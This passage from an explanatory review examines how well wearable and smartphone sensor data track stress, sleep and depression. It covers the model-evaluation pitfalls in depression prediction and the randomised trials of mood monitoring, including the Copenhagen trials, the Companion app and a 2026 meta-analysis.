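| Sleep quality | Hours of sleep | 709 | 0.33 hours (20 minutes) longer | 0.26 |

The standardised link is the change in the watch's reading, in standard deviations, when the rating rises by one standard deviation. A value of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. For stress, the link is so weak that a rise in a student's rating from 1 to 7 predicted a watch score only about three points higher. Time of day mattered far more, with evening scores averaging about 23 points above morning scores for the same rating.

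The link also varied a good deal between students. If the links follow a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, about a third of students had lower watch scores when they felt more stressed. The result did not depend much on timing. The researchers tried 15 time windows, from 15 minutes to four hours long, placed before, around or after the prompt, and the change per rating point stayed between 0.17 and 0.67. Using the highest score in each window instead of the average strengthened the link only slightly.

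WARN-D excluded students who already had moderate or severe depression, and participants rated their stress at only 2.4 out of 7 on average. With so few high ratings, any link with the sensor data was harder to find. The match was no better or worse among students with more depressive symptoms, but the study can't show whether that holds for people who are seriously ill.

The sleep result is more encouraging, especially as the two measures cover different aspects of sleep. Someone can sleep for nine hours and still sleep badly. However, Siepe and colleagues caution that Garmin watches may overestimate sleep compared with polysomnography, a laboratory method that records brain activity and other signals overnight.

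Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) tested the same watch in a laboratory for *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*. Sixty people alternated between resting and mentally stressful tasks while wearing the watch and a chest strap that recorded the heart's electrical signal. Garmin's stress score differed between rest and stress, and it correlated with heart rate and HRV from the strap. But it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate alone predicted this better.

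### HRV overnight

Many wearables give their main advice in the morning, based on heart rate variability (HRV) during the night. In *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave 39 adults a Whoop wristband for three months and asked them to answer true-or-false questions about themselves every day. HRV averaged 63.5 milliseconds on days when people reported stress and 63.1 on other days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected HRV to be lower on stressed days.

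Some of the other answers did go with HRV:

| Daily answer | Average HRV if true (ms) | Average HRV if false (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt stressed | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Felt nervous or anxious | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| Felt energised | 64.1 | 66.9 |
| Felt emotionally and mentally stable | 64.0 | 60.7 |
| Felt recovered | 64.5 | 61.7 |
| Drank alcohol | 54.5 | 66.2 |

The gap in HRV for alcohol is nearly 30 times the gap for stress, so an unusually low reading may reflect drinking the night before more than worry. People also had slightly lower HRV when they felt energised, so a device might advise them to rest at those times.

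PepsiCo paid for the study and employs the researchers, most of them at its Gatorade Sports Science Institute. A drinks company has no obvious way to gain from finding no link between HRV and stress. The funding matters more for another result, that HRV was higher on days when people thought they had drunk enough fluids.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers pooled everyone's days together without allowing for the fact that each person contributed many of them. HRV varies widely between people, so if those with naturally high HRV happened to report stress more often, this could have hidden a real drop in each person's HRV on stressful days. Ungaro and colleagues acknowledge that future work should use models suited to repeated measurements. They also cite a 14-day study in which Hannon and colleagues measured HRV each morning with a chest strap and found that higher HRV went with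 better ratings of stress, fatigue and sleep. The evidence on overnight HRV is therefore mixed. The comparison in Siepe and colleagues' study is more secure because it separated each student's changes from differences between students.

### Why the heart doesn't reveal the cause

The sinoatrial node, a small patch of tissue in the heart, sets the heart's rhythm. Sympathetic nerves speed it up, and the vagus nerve, part of the parasympathetic system, slows it down. The brain adjusts both according to how much blood the body needs or seems about to need. A watch records only the effect on the timing of heartbeats, so Garmin's score can't show what raised it.

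Psychologists often describe feelings by their arousal, which is how activated a person is, and their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Heart rate mostly follows arousal. This may explain why sensor measures of stress correlated with positive as well as negative mood in daily life in two earlier studies that Siepe and colleagues cite. It also fits Ungaro and colleagues' finding on feeling energised, a pleasant and highly aroused state.

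This may also help explain why the link was positive for some students and negative for others. If a student's heart races mainly before deadlines, their watch score will tend to rise with stress, while the score of a student whose heart races mainly at football matches and parties will tend to rise when life is going well.

Physical causes also add noise. Siepe and colleagues describe a study by Guan and colleagues in which the same model of watch showed higher stress scores after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The body was presumably reacting to the vaccine, so the watch may have measured a real physical response.

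Better sensors would not remove the problem. Siepe and colleagues also cite a review of laboratory experiments in which volunteers went through a stressful task while researchers measured their bodies with proper equipment. Even then, the bodily response often did not match how stressed people felt. Garmin's software may make the match worse. About 57% of the watch's stress readings fell between 0 and 25, Garmin's "resting" band, with an unnatural cut-off at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed.

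### Depression over weeks

Lee, Kang and Lee (2026), in *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, reviewed 132 studies of digital measures in depression, with 57,852 participants. Most of the studies differed too much in their measurements or reporting to be combined, so the pooled averages come from only 22 studies and 6,947 people. The table gives some of the comparisons between people with and without depression.

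| Measure | Studies (people) | Average difference in people with depression | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to fall asleep | 5 (292) | 4.75 minutes longer | 2.46 to 7.04 longer | 0.01 to 10.27 longer |
| Time in bed | 3 (236) | 31.8 minutes longer | 18.2 to 45.4 longer | 2.3 to 55.2 longer |
| Activity counts (amount of movement) | 5 (462) | 0.71 standard deviations lower | 0.09 to 1.33 lower | 2.18 lower to 0.71 higher |
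| Total sleep | 8 (1,175) | 2.65 minutes shorter | 15.8 shorter to 10.5 longer | 35.1 shorter to 29.6 longer |
| Heart rate | 5 (4,387) | 2.8 beats a minute higher | 2.6 lower to 8.2 higher | 7.5 lower to 13.1 higher |

Lee and colleagues found that people with depression took longer to fall asleep, spent more time in bed and moved less than people without it, but they rated their certainty in these findings as low. Total sleep and heart rate did not differ reliably between the groups, and they rated their certainty in those results as very low.

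The confidence interval shows how uncertain the researchers are about the average difference across all settings. The prediction interval shows where the true average difference would probably fall in one new setting, such as another clinic using another device. For activity, the confidence interval excludes zero, so depressed people move less on average. But the prediction interval runs from a very large reduction to a sizeable increase, so in a new clinic, patients with depression could be more active than the comparison group.

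Both intervals describe group averages, and individuals vary much more than averages do. If activity in both groups follows bell curves with the same spread, the average difference of 0.71 standard deviations means that about 24% of people without depression move less than the average person with it. Someone who picked one person at random from each group and guessed that the less active one was depressed would be right about 69% of the time. The five-minute difference in time taken to fall asleep is even less informative about one person, since most people vary by more than that from night to night.

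Location data show a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues found that studies fairly consistently linked depression to more time at home and less varied movement, but the links are weak. *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* (Terhorst, Messner and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found depression severity had a correlation of −0.25 with distance travelled and 0.10 with time at home. Squaring these correlations shows that distance accounts for about 6% of the variation in severity and time at home for about 1%.

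Some plausible signals fail when researchers test them. Depression can slow people's movements or make them restless, so several groups have tried to detect it from the rhythm of typing. In *Tapping into truth* (2025), 895 Australian adolescents completed a typing task on their phones, and researchers found no link between these symptoms and the timing or number of keystrokes. In *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* (2025), a small proof-of-concept study of adolescents in treatment, those who visited more places and spent less time at home reported being more active and engaged, but researchers found no such link for distance from home. Even very similar features can differ in whether they match what people report, and researchers who test many features are likely to find some that match by chance.

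### How researchers score a model

Most studies of depression prediction combine many features in one model and report its accuracy or its area under the curve (AUC). Accuracy is the share of people the model classifies correctly, and it can be misleading. In Terhorst and colleagues' sample, 18.7% of participants scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a common cut-off for clinically relevant depression. A model that classified everyone as below the cut-off would be 81% accurate but would identify none of these participants.

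A model usually gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score above which it flags a person as depressed. A low threshold catches most depressed people (high sensitivity) but also flags many healthy ones (low specificity), while a high threshold does the opposite. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. To calculate it, researchers plot the share of depressed people flagged against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged at every threshold, then measure the area under the resulting curve.

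The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen depressed person than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose three depressed people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy people score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The depressed person with 0.9 scores higher than all four healthy people, the one with 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one with 0.4 scores higher than two. The depressed person therefore has the higher score in nine of the 12 possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.75. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

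The 69% figure for activity is therefore an AUC of 0.69. The same calculation gives a prediction interval of about 0.31 to 0.94 for new settings. At 0.31, treating inactivity as a sign of depression would be wrong more often than right. AUC doesn't show how many of the people a model flags are depressed, because that also depends on how common depression is in the group.

### Testing on new people

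A model's score also depends on whose data researchers test it on. They normally train the model on some of the data and test it on the rest, and they can split the data in several ways.

| Data used for the test | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen days from people whose other days trained the model | The model can fill gaps in records it already has |
| Later days from the same people | The model can follow known patients over time |
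| New people from the same group | The model may work for similar people, such as other students at the same university |
| People from another place, year or population | The model may work in a product sold to the public |

The easiest test for a model is to predict scores on randomly chosen days from people whose other days were in its training data. For example, a woman with severe depression may always have got up at five. A model trained on 50 of her 60 days can link that unusual habit to her high depression score and give the right answer for the other ten. It would be wrong about a healthy baker who gets up at the same time, because it has in effect learned to identify the woman and has learned nothing about depression.

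In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well to large demographically heterogeneous samples* (2021), Müller and colleagues used location data to predict depression. Their model reached an AUC of 0.82 among 57 students, but the same procedure reached only 0.57 among 5,262 people across the United States. Three modelling methods gave the same pattern. Training on groups of more similar people barely helped, so the variety of the larger sample can't fully explain the drop. The 0.82 may have been partly luck, which is more likely in a group of 57.

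For *GLOBEM* (2022), Xu and colleagues collected four datasets of phone and wearable data from more than 500 people at two institutions over two years. They then rebuilt nine published methods for detecting depression and found that the methods did not carry over well from one dataset to another. Eight general techniques designed for this problem did barely better than always guessing the more common answer. The team's new method did better, but they described the gain as incremental.

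The difficulty remains in later work, partly because few researchers follow patients for long. Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, searched for studies published from 2012 to 2022 in which researchers collected at least 12 weeks of sensor data from people diagnosed with depression. Nine of the 12,997 articles they found qualified. In the four that gave accuracy figures, models predicted depression with 81% to 91% accuracy, and accuracy was higher when the models were personalised or used several kinds of data. A personalised model learns from the same person's past data, so this is mainly evidence about monitoring patients whose earlier data are available.

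Lee and colleagues found a related problem in studies of diagnostic accuracy, whose participants often did not resemble the people the tools were meant for. Research on stress detection has the same weakness. Sathyanarayana and colleagues found that 84 of the 134 studies they reviewed reused existing datasets and only four justified their sample size.

### A separate model for each person

If a model that works for one group fails in another, researchers can build one for each patient. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, followed 15 adults with recurrent depression for up to a year. Participants wore a Samsung watch, used an app that recorded phone data, and rated each of two core symptoms from 0 to 10 every evening, for a total out of 20. Four supplied too few ratings to analyse.

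For each of the other 11 people, the researchers trained a model on at least 60 days of data and then predicted the evening ratings for up to 30 days afterwards. They repeated this at different points in the year. They compared the model with a simple alternative that always predicted the person's average rating from the training period. One type of model, which added up the effects of the features, beat the average in eight of the 11 people. A second type, which allowed more complicated relationships, also beat it in eight, though not quite the same eight. Neither type beat the average in two people.

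The gains were mostly small. The simpler type of model reduced the average error by between 0.05 and 1.23 points on the 20-point scale, and by less than 0.15 points in five of the eight people. Before the study, the researchers had decided that a useful model should explain at least 30% of the variation in a person's ratings and have an average error below one point. No participant's model met both criteria. The researchers then replaced these criteria with a statistical test of whether the model predicted ratings better than the person's average rating did, and they disclosed the change.

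The sensors may not have produced all of the gain. The models also used short voice recordings that participants made in response to daily questions, as well as the day of the week, the month and the time since the study began, which could capture a slow improvement or a bad winter without any sensor data. The baseline, each person's average from earlier months, is also easy to outperform when symptoms shift. The previous evening's rating would probably have been harder to outperform, since a mood often lasts for several days.

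The useful features differed from person to person. Regularity of movement helped in most people, HRV stood out in two, and app use in another. In four people, gaps in the data contributed noticeably to the predictions, perhaps because someone who is getting worse stops charging the watch or answering the phone. This variety supports the clinical researchers' view that a signal can be interpreted only in relation to a particular patient. It also makes it harder to monitor many people, because each person's model needed at least two months of daily ratings before it could predict anything, and the researchers did not test the models on anyone else.

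### Whether sensors add to asking

When people already answer questions about how they feel, sensor data are useful only if they add information. Terhorst and colleagues tested this with 107 people in Germany, whose phones recorded screen use, app use, location and calls. Participants also completed ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which they rated their mood, energy and stress three times a day and answered other questions, such as how satisfied they were with their social contact. The researchers averaged each person's data over two weeks and used the averages to estimate their PHQ-8 score, which covers the same two weeks.

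The EMA answers explained 35% of the variation in depression scores between people, the phone data 20%, and both together 45%. Scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points on the questionnaire, so guessing the average for everyone would typically be off by about that much. Phone data alone would reduce the typical error to about 4.0 points, EMA alone to 3.6, and both together to 3.3.

The phone data added about ten percentage points to what EMA explained, but that estimate is probably too high for new people. The researchers began with 102 features, kept those that correlated with depression in these 107 people, and measured the model's performance on the same 107. Some features will have been kept by chance, although their measure partially corrects for the number of features in the final model. They call the study exploratory and say that others need to confirm it before clinics use such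 models. The sample was also young and mostly well, and the researchers had dropped 94 of the 201 people who filled in the questionnaire because too much of their data was missing.

EMA had an advantage in this comparison because its questions and the PHQ-8 both ask people how they have been feeling, so someone who tends to answer gloomily will do so on both. Phone data don't have this bias, which makes their smaller contribution more interesting. However, people with higher depression scores made longer phone calls on average and kept a more regular routine of places, which doesn't match the usual picture of withdrawal. They also used their phones for longer at a time, but the study can't show whether low mood caused the longer use or resulted from it.

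### What teenagers type

Text can show whether a feeling is unpleasant and what caused it, which a pulse reading can't. For example, someone might type "I failed and I can't face them." Phones can collect such text from the keyboard without asking the user anything, and language models can now interpret it.

According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), a group led by Isaac Treves found that large language models could use teenagers' smartphone data to predict depressed moods within days. The group is developing an app that would respond to such predictions by nudging teenagers towards more positive thought patterns. Treves also co-wrote *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), which covers a more urgent use of the same kind of data.

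Some of the evidence on text concerns new episodes of depression rather than daily mood. *Smartphone language and resting‐state EEG indicators of self‐focused attention* (2025) followed adolescents for 12 months and collected what they typed on their own phones. Among those who had recovered from an earlier depression, the use of words such as "I" and "me" predicted the risk of another episode. There was reason to expect this, because psychologists think excessive attention to oneself helps bring on depression and keep it going.

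A model can predict depressed mood and still make many errors. Teenagers' moods fall often, so an app that acts within days would have to distinguish a bad week from the start of an illness. It would also have to work for teenagers who type in another language, use slang the researchers did not encounter, or share a phone with a sibling. Models based on text may transfer between groups better than those based on step counts, because language models already contain general knowledge of words, but they need to be tested on new people, a test the location models failed. Using text also seriously intrudes on privacy, since the software has to process what teenagers write to their friends.

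### Self-report as an imperfect standard

Supporters of passive monitoring can argue that self-reports are a faulty standard for judging sensor data, and Siepe and colleagues partly agree. They measured stress with a single question and note that the word "stress" covers several different things.

Random errors in people's answers weaken correlations. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. The PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, has an estimated reliability of 0.87. Correcting for its error would slightly raise the share of variation explained by phone data in Terhorst and colleagues' study, from 20% to about 24%.

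No plausible amount of random error in people's answers could hide a strong link between the watch score and reported stress. Even if the watch score had no random error and the stress question had a very poor reliability of 0.1, correcting for the error in the answers would raise the observed link only from 0.026 to about 0.08, which is still very weak.

The formula doesn't cover consistent errors, so they are harder to rule out. Some people may not notice that they are under strain, or may not want to admit it, and the watch data could then be accurate. Siepe and colleagues cite a study by Collins and colleagues in which self-reports and sensor data differed more in people with more depressive symptoms, possibly because depression affects memory. Siepe and colleagues found no such pattern for stress, although they had few participants with serious symptoms.

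How much weight a person's own report deserves depends on what the device is supposed to measure. For sleep duration, a laboratory recording can show that the sleeper is wrong. A clinician can question a patient's account of depression by asking about work, appetite or friends, although clinicians also rely heavily on what patients tell them and often disagree with each other. For a momentary feeling, there is no better evidence than the person's own report. If a watch shows high stress but its wearer feels fine, the reading may reflect a real physical state, but it does not show that the wearer feels stressed.

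Siepe and colleagues think a sensor reading that differs from a person's own report could still be useful, because it may contain information that people can't report. To be useful, it would have to help predict later events such as a relapse, and the evidence for that is uneven so far. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (2026), a review, describes a series of studies by Ludwig and colleagues in which calls, screen time and other phone use changed in the one or two weeks before episodes of depression. Fewer measures changed before mania, and in a separate analysis the results varied with the measure and the period the researchers chose.

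## Trials of monitoring against ordinary care

Trials that compare monitoring with ordinary care can show whether it helps patients. That depends on how people act on the mood estimates as well as on how accurate they are. For example, an estimate that is often wrong could still help if it prompts a nurse to call at the right moment. A group in Copenhagen has run four randomised trials with versions of one phone system and found no clear benefit for symptoms or hospital admissions. The most favourable result comes from a small American trial of an app called Companion, which the app's maker sponsored.

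### The Copenhagen trials

| Trial | Patients | Length | Comparison group | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 with bipolar disorder, 67 analysed | 6 months | Smartphone without monitoring | Depressive and manic symptoms | No overall difference |
| MONARCA II | 129 with bipolar disorder | 9 months | Smartphone without monitoring | Depressive and manic symptoms | No significant difference |
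| Bipolar readmission trial | 98, after a hospital stay | 6 months | Usual care | Rate and duration of readmissions | No effect |
| Depression readmission trial | 120, after a hospital stay | 6 months | Usual care | Rate and duration of readmissions | No effect |

*Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2015) tested the first version, called MONARCA, on patients of a specialist clinic. A daily alarm prompted the monitored patients to rate their mood, stress, sleep and other things on a smartphone. A study nurse reviewed the entries and contacted anyone who seemed to be getting worse. The comparison group used a smartphone normally, so having a phone could not by itself explain a difference between the groups. Once a month, a doctor who did not know which group a patient was in rated their symptoms.

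The groups did not differ overall, but when the researchers analysed parts of the data separately, monitoring seemed to prolong depressive symptoms and reduce manic ones. The patients were not very ill to begin with. *Associations between the cortisol awakening response and patient-evaluated stress and mood instability* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frøkjær and colleagues, 2021) gives their median scores during the trial as 8 out of 52 for depression and 2 out of 60 for mania, so there was little mania for monitoring to reduce.

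MONARCA I is also weak evidence about passive sensing. The phones logged movement, calls and text messages, but the trial tested the patients' own ratings and the nurse's response to them. Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues (2014) set out their plan for the second trial in *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity*. They reasoned that ratings alone might miss the first signs of an episode, so they developed Monsenso, the version described earlier, which combined the ratings with passive data from the phone. It also extracted features of the patient's voice during phone calls without recording the conversation.

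MONARCA II invited people who had already left the specialist clinic and were continuing treatment elsewhere, and assigned two to monitoring for every one assigned to an ordinary phone. A nurse reviewed the monitoring data two or three times a week. At first, the nurse responded if a patient rated their mood at −2 or lower, on a scale from −3 to +3, for two days or more, or if their sleep changed by an hour or more for over three days. After two to four weeks, the nurse and the patient adjusted these thresholds for that patient.

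*The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019) again found no benefit for symptoms. Depressive symptoms tended to be worse in the monitored group, as they had in MONARCA I, though in both trials the difference could have been due to chance. *Reducing the rate of psychiatric re-admissions in bipolar disorder* (2021) calls both MONARCA trials negative but suggests that monitoring may improve patients' self-reported quality of life and reduce their perceived stress.

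In *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions among patients with unipolar disorder*, Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues (2017) describe their plan for two further trials, this time in people leaving hospital. They explain that these patients may wait a month or more for an appointment, and cite a more than 300-fold increase in suicide risk during the first week after discharge. A nurse who sees daily data might notice a relapse during that wait. Because the first trial hinted that monitoring might prolong depression, the researchers wanted to pay more attention to it. They added modules of cognitive behavioural therapy to the app, partly to reduce rumination, which means repeatedly going over one's troubles.

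Denmark gives every resident an identification number, so the researchers planned to count readmissions in a national register, even among patients who stopped taking part. In the bipolar trial, 53% of the comparison group dropped out, against 22% of the monitored group. This difference weakens the comparison of symptoms much more than the count of readmissions.

The depression trial, by Tønning and colleagues (2021), found no difference in depressive symptoms either. Monitored patients scored higher on a questionnaire about recovery, and they tended to report better wellbeing and more satisfaction with treatment. However, the trial's plan listed ten of these further outcomes for people with depression. If the ten were independent and monitoring did nothing, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant would be about 40%.

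Both readmission trials also recruited fewer than the 200 people planned for each. If 30% of each group of 60 in the depression trial were readmitted, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 16 percentage points either way, so the null result could not rule out that monitoring prevents half of all readmissions.

The plan for MONARCA II lists the company Monsenso among the researchers' affiliations. Such ties are hardly a concern when the results are negative, since the usual suspicion is that they make results look too favorable.

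### The Companion trial

*Mobile Monitoring System vs Usual Care in Depression, Psychological Health* (Place and colleagues, 2020) describes a US trial that relied much more on passive sensing. For six months, the Companion app collected call logs, text message logs and location from patients' Android phones, and software used these to estimate fatigue, social isolation and loss of interest. The app did not ask patients to rate their mood, but they could leave short voice recordings, from which the software estimated depressed mood. Patients saw the four scores in the app, and their clinicians saw them on a dashboard that they were supposed to check during daily work, in weekly team meetings and before seeing the patient.

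The researchers recruited patients from two primary care clinics at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and randomly assigned 33 to usual care and 35 to usual care plus the app. After six months, the app group had improved more on a version of the Patient Health Questionnaire that measures depression (P = 0.042) and on the Schwartz Outcome Scale, which measures general psychological health (P = 0.045). Group assignment accounted for about 8% of the variation in score changes on each measure (partial eta squared of 0.08).

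The published figures imply that the app group's depression scores improved by about 0.57 standard deviations more than the other group's. That would be a medium effect, much larger than any in the Copenhagen trials. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 1.12, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The ordinary SMD may also be lower, because this estimate uses the standard deviation of people's changes in score, which is usually smaller than the standard deviation of the scores themselves when scores are stable over time.

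Several features of the trial make the result fragile. It had two primary outcomes, and a common safeguard in that case is to require a P value below 0.025 for each instead of 0.05. Neither result met that threshold, although it is stricter than necessary when outcomes are closely related, as these are. The analysis covered only 53 of the 68 people, because 13 did not receive their assigned care and two more did not complete the follow-up. If people who disliked the app were more likely to leave, the remaining group would look better than it should. Patients also knew whether they had the app and rated their own symptoms.

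It is also unclear how the app would have helped. The researchers hoped the scores would improve conversations between patients and clinicians. Of the 28 people in the app group, 15 answered a survey at the end. Only four of them had directly discussed their scores with a clinician, and eight thought the app had at least somewhat improved communication.

The company was heavily involved in the trial. Veeva's *Dashboards for clinician monitoring of patients through a mobile sensing platform*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, names Cogito Health as the sponsor and lists the US National Institutes of Health among the funders. Skyler Place, the first author, worked for Cogito, according to the affiliations in Place, Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues (2017), *Behavioral Indicators on a Mobile Sensing Platform Predict Clinically Validated Psychiatric Symptoms*. Cogito later launched a spin-off,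 CompanionMx, to sell the system, as Fierce Electronics reported in *Sensors & App Provide Mobile Mental Health Solution*. Danielle Blanch-Hartigan, the trial's corresponding author, consulted for CompanionMx, according to Healio's *Mobile monitoring system improves depressive symptoms, patient-clinician communication* (2020). An independent team would need to replicate the result, though these ties don't mean it is wrong.

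Researchers register trials in advance so that others can check whether they changed the outcomes after seeing the data. According to Syfrah (2014), a website that reproduces registry entries, the company registered the trial more than a year before it began. The two main outcomes in the entry match those in the article, which counts in the trial's favour. But the entry lists 171 people enrolled at one clinic, while the article describes 68 people from two. The larger figure may include people who were never randomised, but the article does not explain the difference. The entry also lists four secondary outcomes: the cost of care, patient engagement, self-help behaviour and a rating of patients' functioning. The article, a short research letter, gives no results for cost, self-help or functioning, and its closest measure of engagement is the survey.

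### The combined evidence

The most thorough summary of the trials is a January 2026 meta-analysis by Astill Wright and colleagues. They looked for randomised trials in which people with depression or bipolar disorder monitored their mood for at least three months, with ratings at least once a week, and a comparison group did not. They found eight trials with 1,230 participants: the four from Copenhagen, two more in bipolar disorder and two more in unipolar depression (depression without periods of mania). A negative SMD favours monitoring.

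| Symptoms | Comparisons (people) | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania in bipolar disorder | 6 (873) | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
| Depression in bipolar disorder | 6 (873) | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
| Unipolar depression at 6 months | 2 (268) | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Unipolar depression at 12 months | 2 (262) | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

The article's abstract gives the result for mania as 0.16 without the minus sign, which would make a slight benefit look like a slight harm. The results section gives the correct figure, −0.16, and only that figure fits the confidence interval.

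All four averages suggest a small benefit, but none is clearly different from zero. In bipolar depression, the interval is narrow enough to rule out a medium benefit. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points, that interval would run from about a point and a half better to just under a point worse. Depression results also varied more between the bipolar trials than chance would explain. Astill Wright and colleagues estimate that 63% of the variation between results reflects real differences, such as in the patients or programmes.

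The intervals for bipolar disorder are probably a little too narrow, because the analysis must count some people twice. It has 873 participants, but the five trials had 803. Most likely, it counted the discussion forum group in the trial by Gliddon and colleagues twice, because that trial compared the group with two versions of an online programme.

The two results for unipolar depression look the most promising, but neither comes from a trial of passive sensing. Tønning and colleagues ran the only depression trial with passive data, and Astill Wright and colleagues could not include it in the average because they lacked suitable figures. In one of the other two trials, Aikens and colleagues studied 204 patients. An automated system phoned one group every week to ask about their symptoms and medication, and at six months their PHQ-9 scores were 2.5 points better than the comparison group's.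 In the other, Hunkeler and colleagues studied 103 patients and gave one group access to a website with self-monitoring, lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy, a discussion group and messages from a care manager. After two years, about one extra person was in recovery for every eight who had used it.

These are respectable results for remote care, but the people assessing outcomes in these two trials may have known which group each patient was in. Astill Wright and colleagues rated both trials at high risk of bias on this point, although they judged the eight trials to be of good quality overall. Patients in all eight knew whether they were being monitored, which is almost unavoidable.

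Astill Wright and colleagues planned to rate the certainty of their results with GRADE, a standard system that runs from very low to high, but the article's text gives no grades. They describe the evidence on depression as not robust. *Recommendations for Research and Clinical Implementation of Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Rawsthorne and colleagues, June 2026) draws together seven reviews by the same Nottingham-based team and again finds no clear evidence that monitoring improves symptoms. This article does give grades, but only for its advice on how to design monitoring tools. Its advice to offer monitoring mainly to people who are currently well but at risk of relapse is graded very low because it depends on a single trial of a phone programme called Livewell. In that trial, monitoring cut relapses among people at low risk but not in the group as a whole.

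### Trials in psychosis

The meta-analysis covered only mood disorders. Monitoring might do more in psychosis, where relapses are common and often lead to hospital admission. *The ILIA study*, the published plan for a trial of a German-language relapse app, gives a relapse rate of one in three patients within a year, even though antipsychotic drugs reduce the risk.

ILIA will follow 110 outpatients at eight sites for a year. Patients with the app answer ten questions a week. If their score passes a threshold, the software alerts the patient and clinician, who can decide together whether to change the treatment.

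*Mobile health in the specific management of first-episode psychosis*, a literature review, describes a study in which Lewis and colleagues tested ClinTouch, an app that asks patients short questions about their symptoms every day and sends the answers to their clinicians. The app made no overall difference to hallucinations, delusions and similar symptoms after six or 12 weeks. When the researchers analysed each site separately, patients in an early intervention service scored about three points better with the app (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 5.49). Early intervention teams may respond to alerts faster, but analysing sites separately also makes chance findings more likely.

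The second study, by Bonet and colleagues, found a much larger difference. After 19 months, 20% of patients using the ReMindCare app had relapsed, compared with 58% of those receiving usual care. Unless patients were randomly assigned to the app, the gap could also have arisen because those willing to use it were already more stable. All three apps depend on patients' answers, so even a clear success would not show that passive sensing prevents relapse.

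### Harms recorded in monitoring studies

Researchers have recorded harms so inconsistently that nobody knows how common they are. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment in Depression* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 randomised and non-randomised studies of monitoring in depression and bipolar disorder. Only 15 reported adverse events, and only three used a validated method to measure them. Many of the figures came from people who gave a reason for leaving a study, so they exclude anyone who felt worse but stayed.

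Among the studies that reported harms, about 4% of participants found monitoring burdensome or stressful, and about 2% felt that it had worsened their mood. The pooled figures were 5% for self-harm and 6% for hospital admission, but both happen to people with these illnesses whether or not anyone monitors them. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how many of these events monitoring caused.

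Three randomised trials, two of them from Copenhagen, allowed a comparison of burden and stress. The odds of reporting them were 3.38 times as high with monitoring as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 18.80, so monitoring could make such complaints slightly less common or much more common. In the depression readmission trial, three people found the monitoring stressful and one found it unhelpful.

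In MONARCA I, monitoring had no detectable effect on the morning rise in the stress hormone cortisol, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers measured it in saliva collected at home just after patients woke, at the start of the trial and after three and six months. But with 67 patients and very variable readings, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

Patients' accounts help explain how monitoring might do harm. According to *The User Experience of Ambulatory Assessment and Mood Monitoring in Bipolar Disorder*, participants in seven studies felt that monitoring worsened their mood or anxiety, often because they had to enter a low rating day after day or because the app gave them discouraging feedback. Some became fixated on their low mood and lost hope of recovering. Others found the daily check compulsive and hard to stop.

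Most of these complaints are about answering questions, which passive sensing would not require. An app that shows people the result every morning could still remind them that they are ill. Experiments with false feedback test whether the message alone changes how people feel.

### Why the trials cannot isolate passive sensing

Patients in the later Copenhagen trials received several things at once. Suppose that passive sensing changes their symptoms by *p*, rating their own mood by *r*, contact with the nurse by *n* and the therapy modules by *t*. If the effects simply add up, the difference between the groups is

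*D* = *p* + *r* + *n* + *t*

A trial that compares monitoring with ordinary care measures only the overall difference in outcomes between the two groups. If that difference is close to zero, passive sensing may do nothing, or it may help while the daily ratings do harm. If the monitored group does better, the nurse may account for the whole difference. To isolate the effect of passive sensing, researchers would have to give both groups the ratings, the nurse and the therapy modules, and use passive data in only one of them. None of the eight trials in the meta-analysis did so.

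MONARCA II came closest to having the data for such a comparison, but it could not settle the matter. The researchers expected about half of the participants to use phones, such as iPhones, that could not supply passive data. Comparing monitored patients with and without these data would be unreliable, because people chose their own phones and iPhone users may differ from Android users in other ways. Phones in the comparison group also collected passive data where they could, so among patients whose phones could supply the data, the trial compared using it with only recording it.

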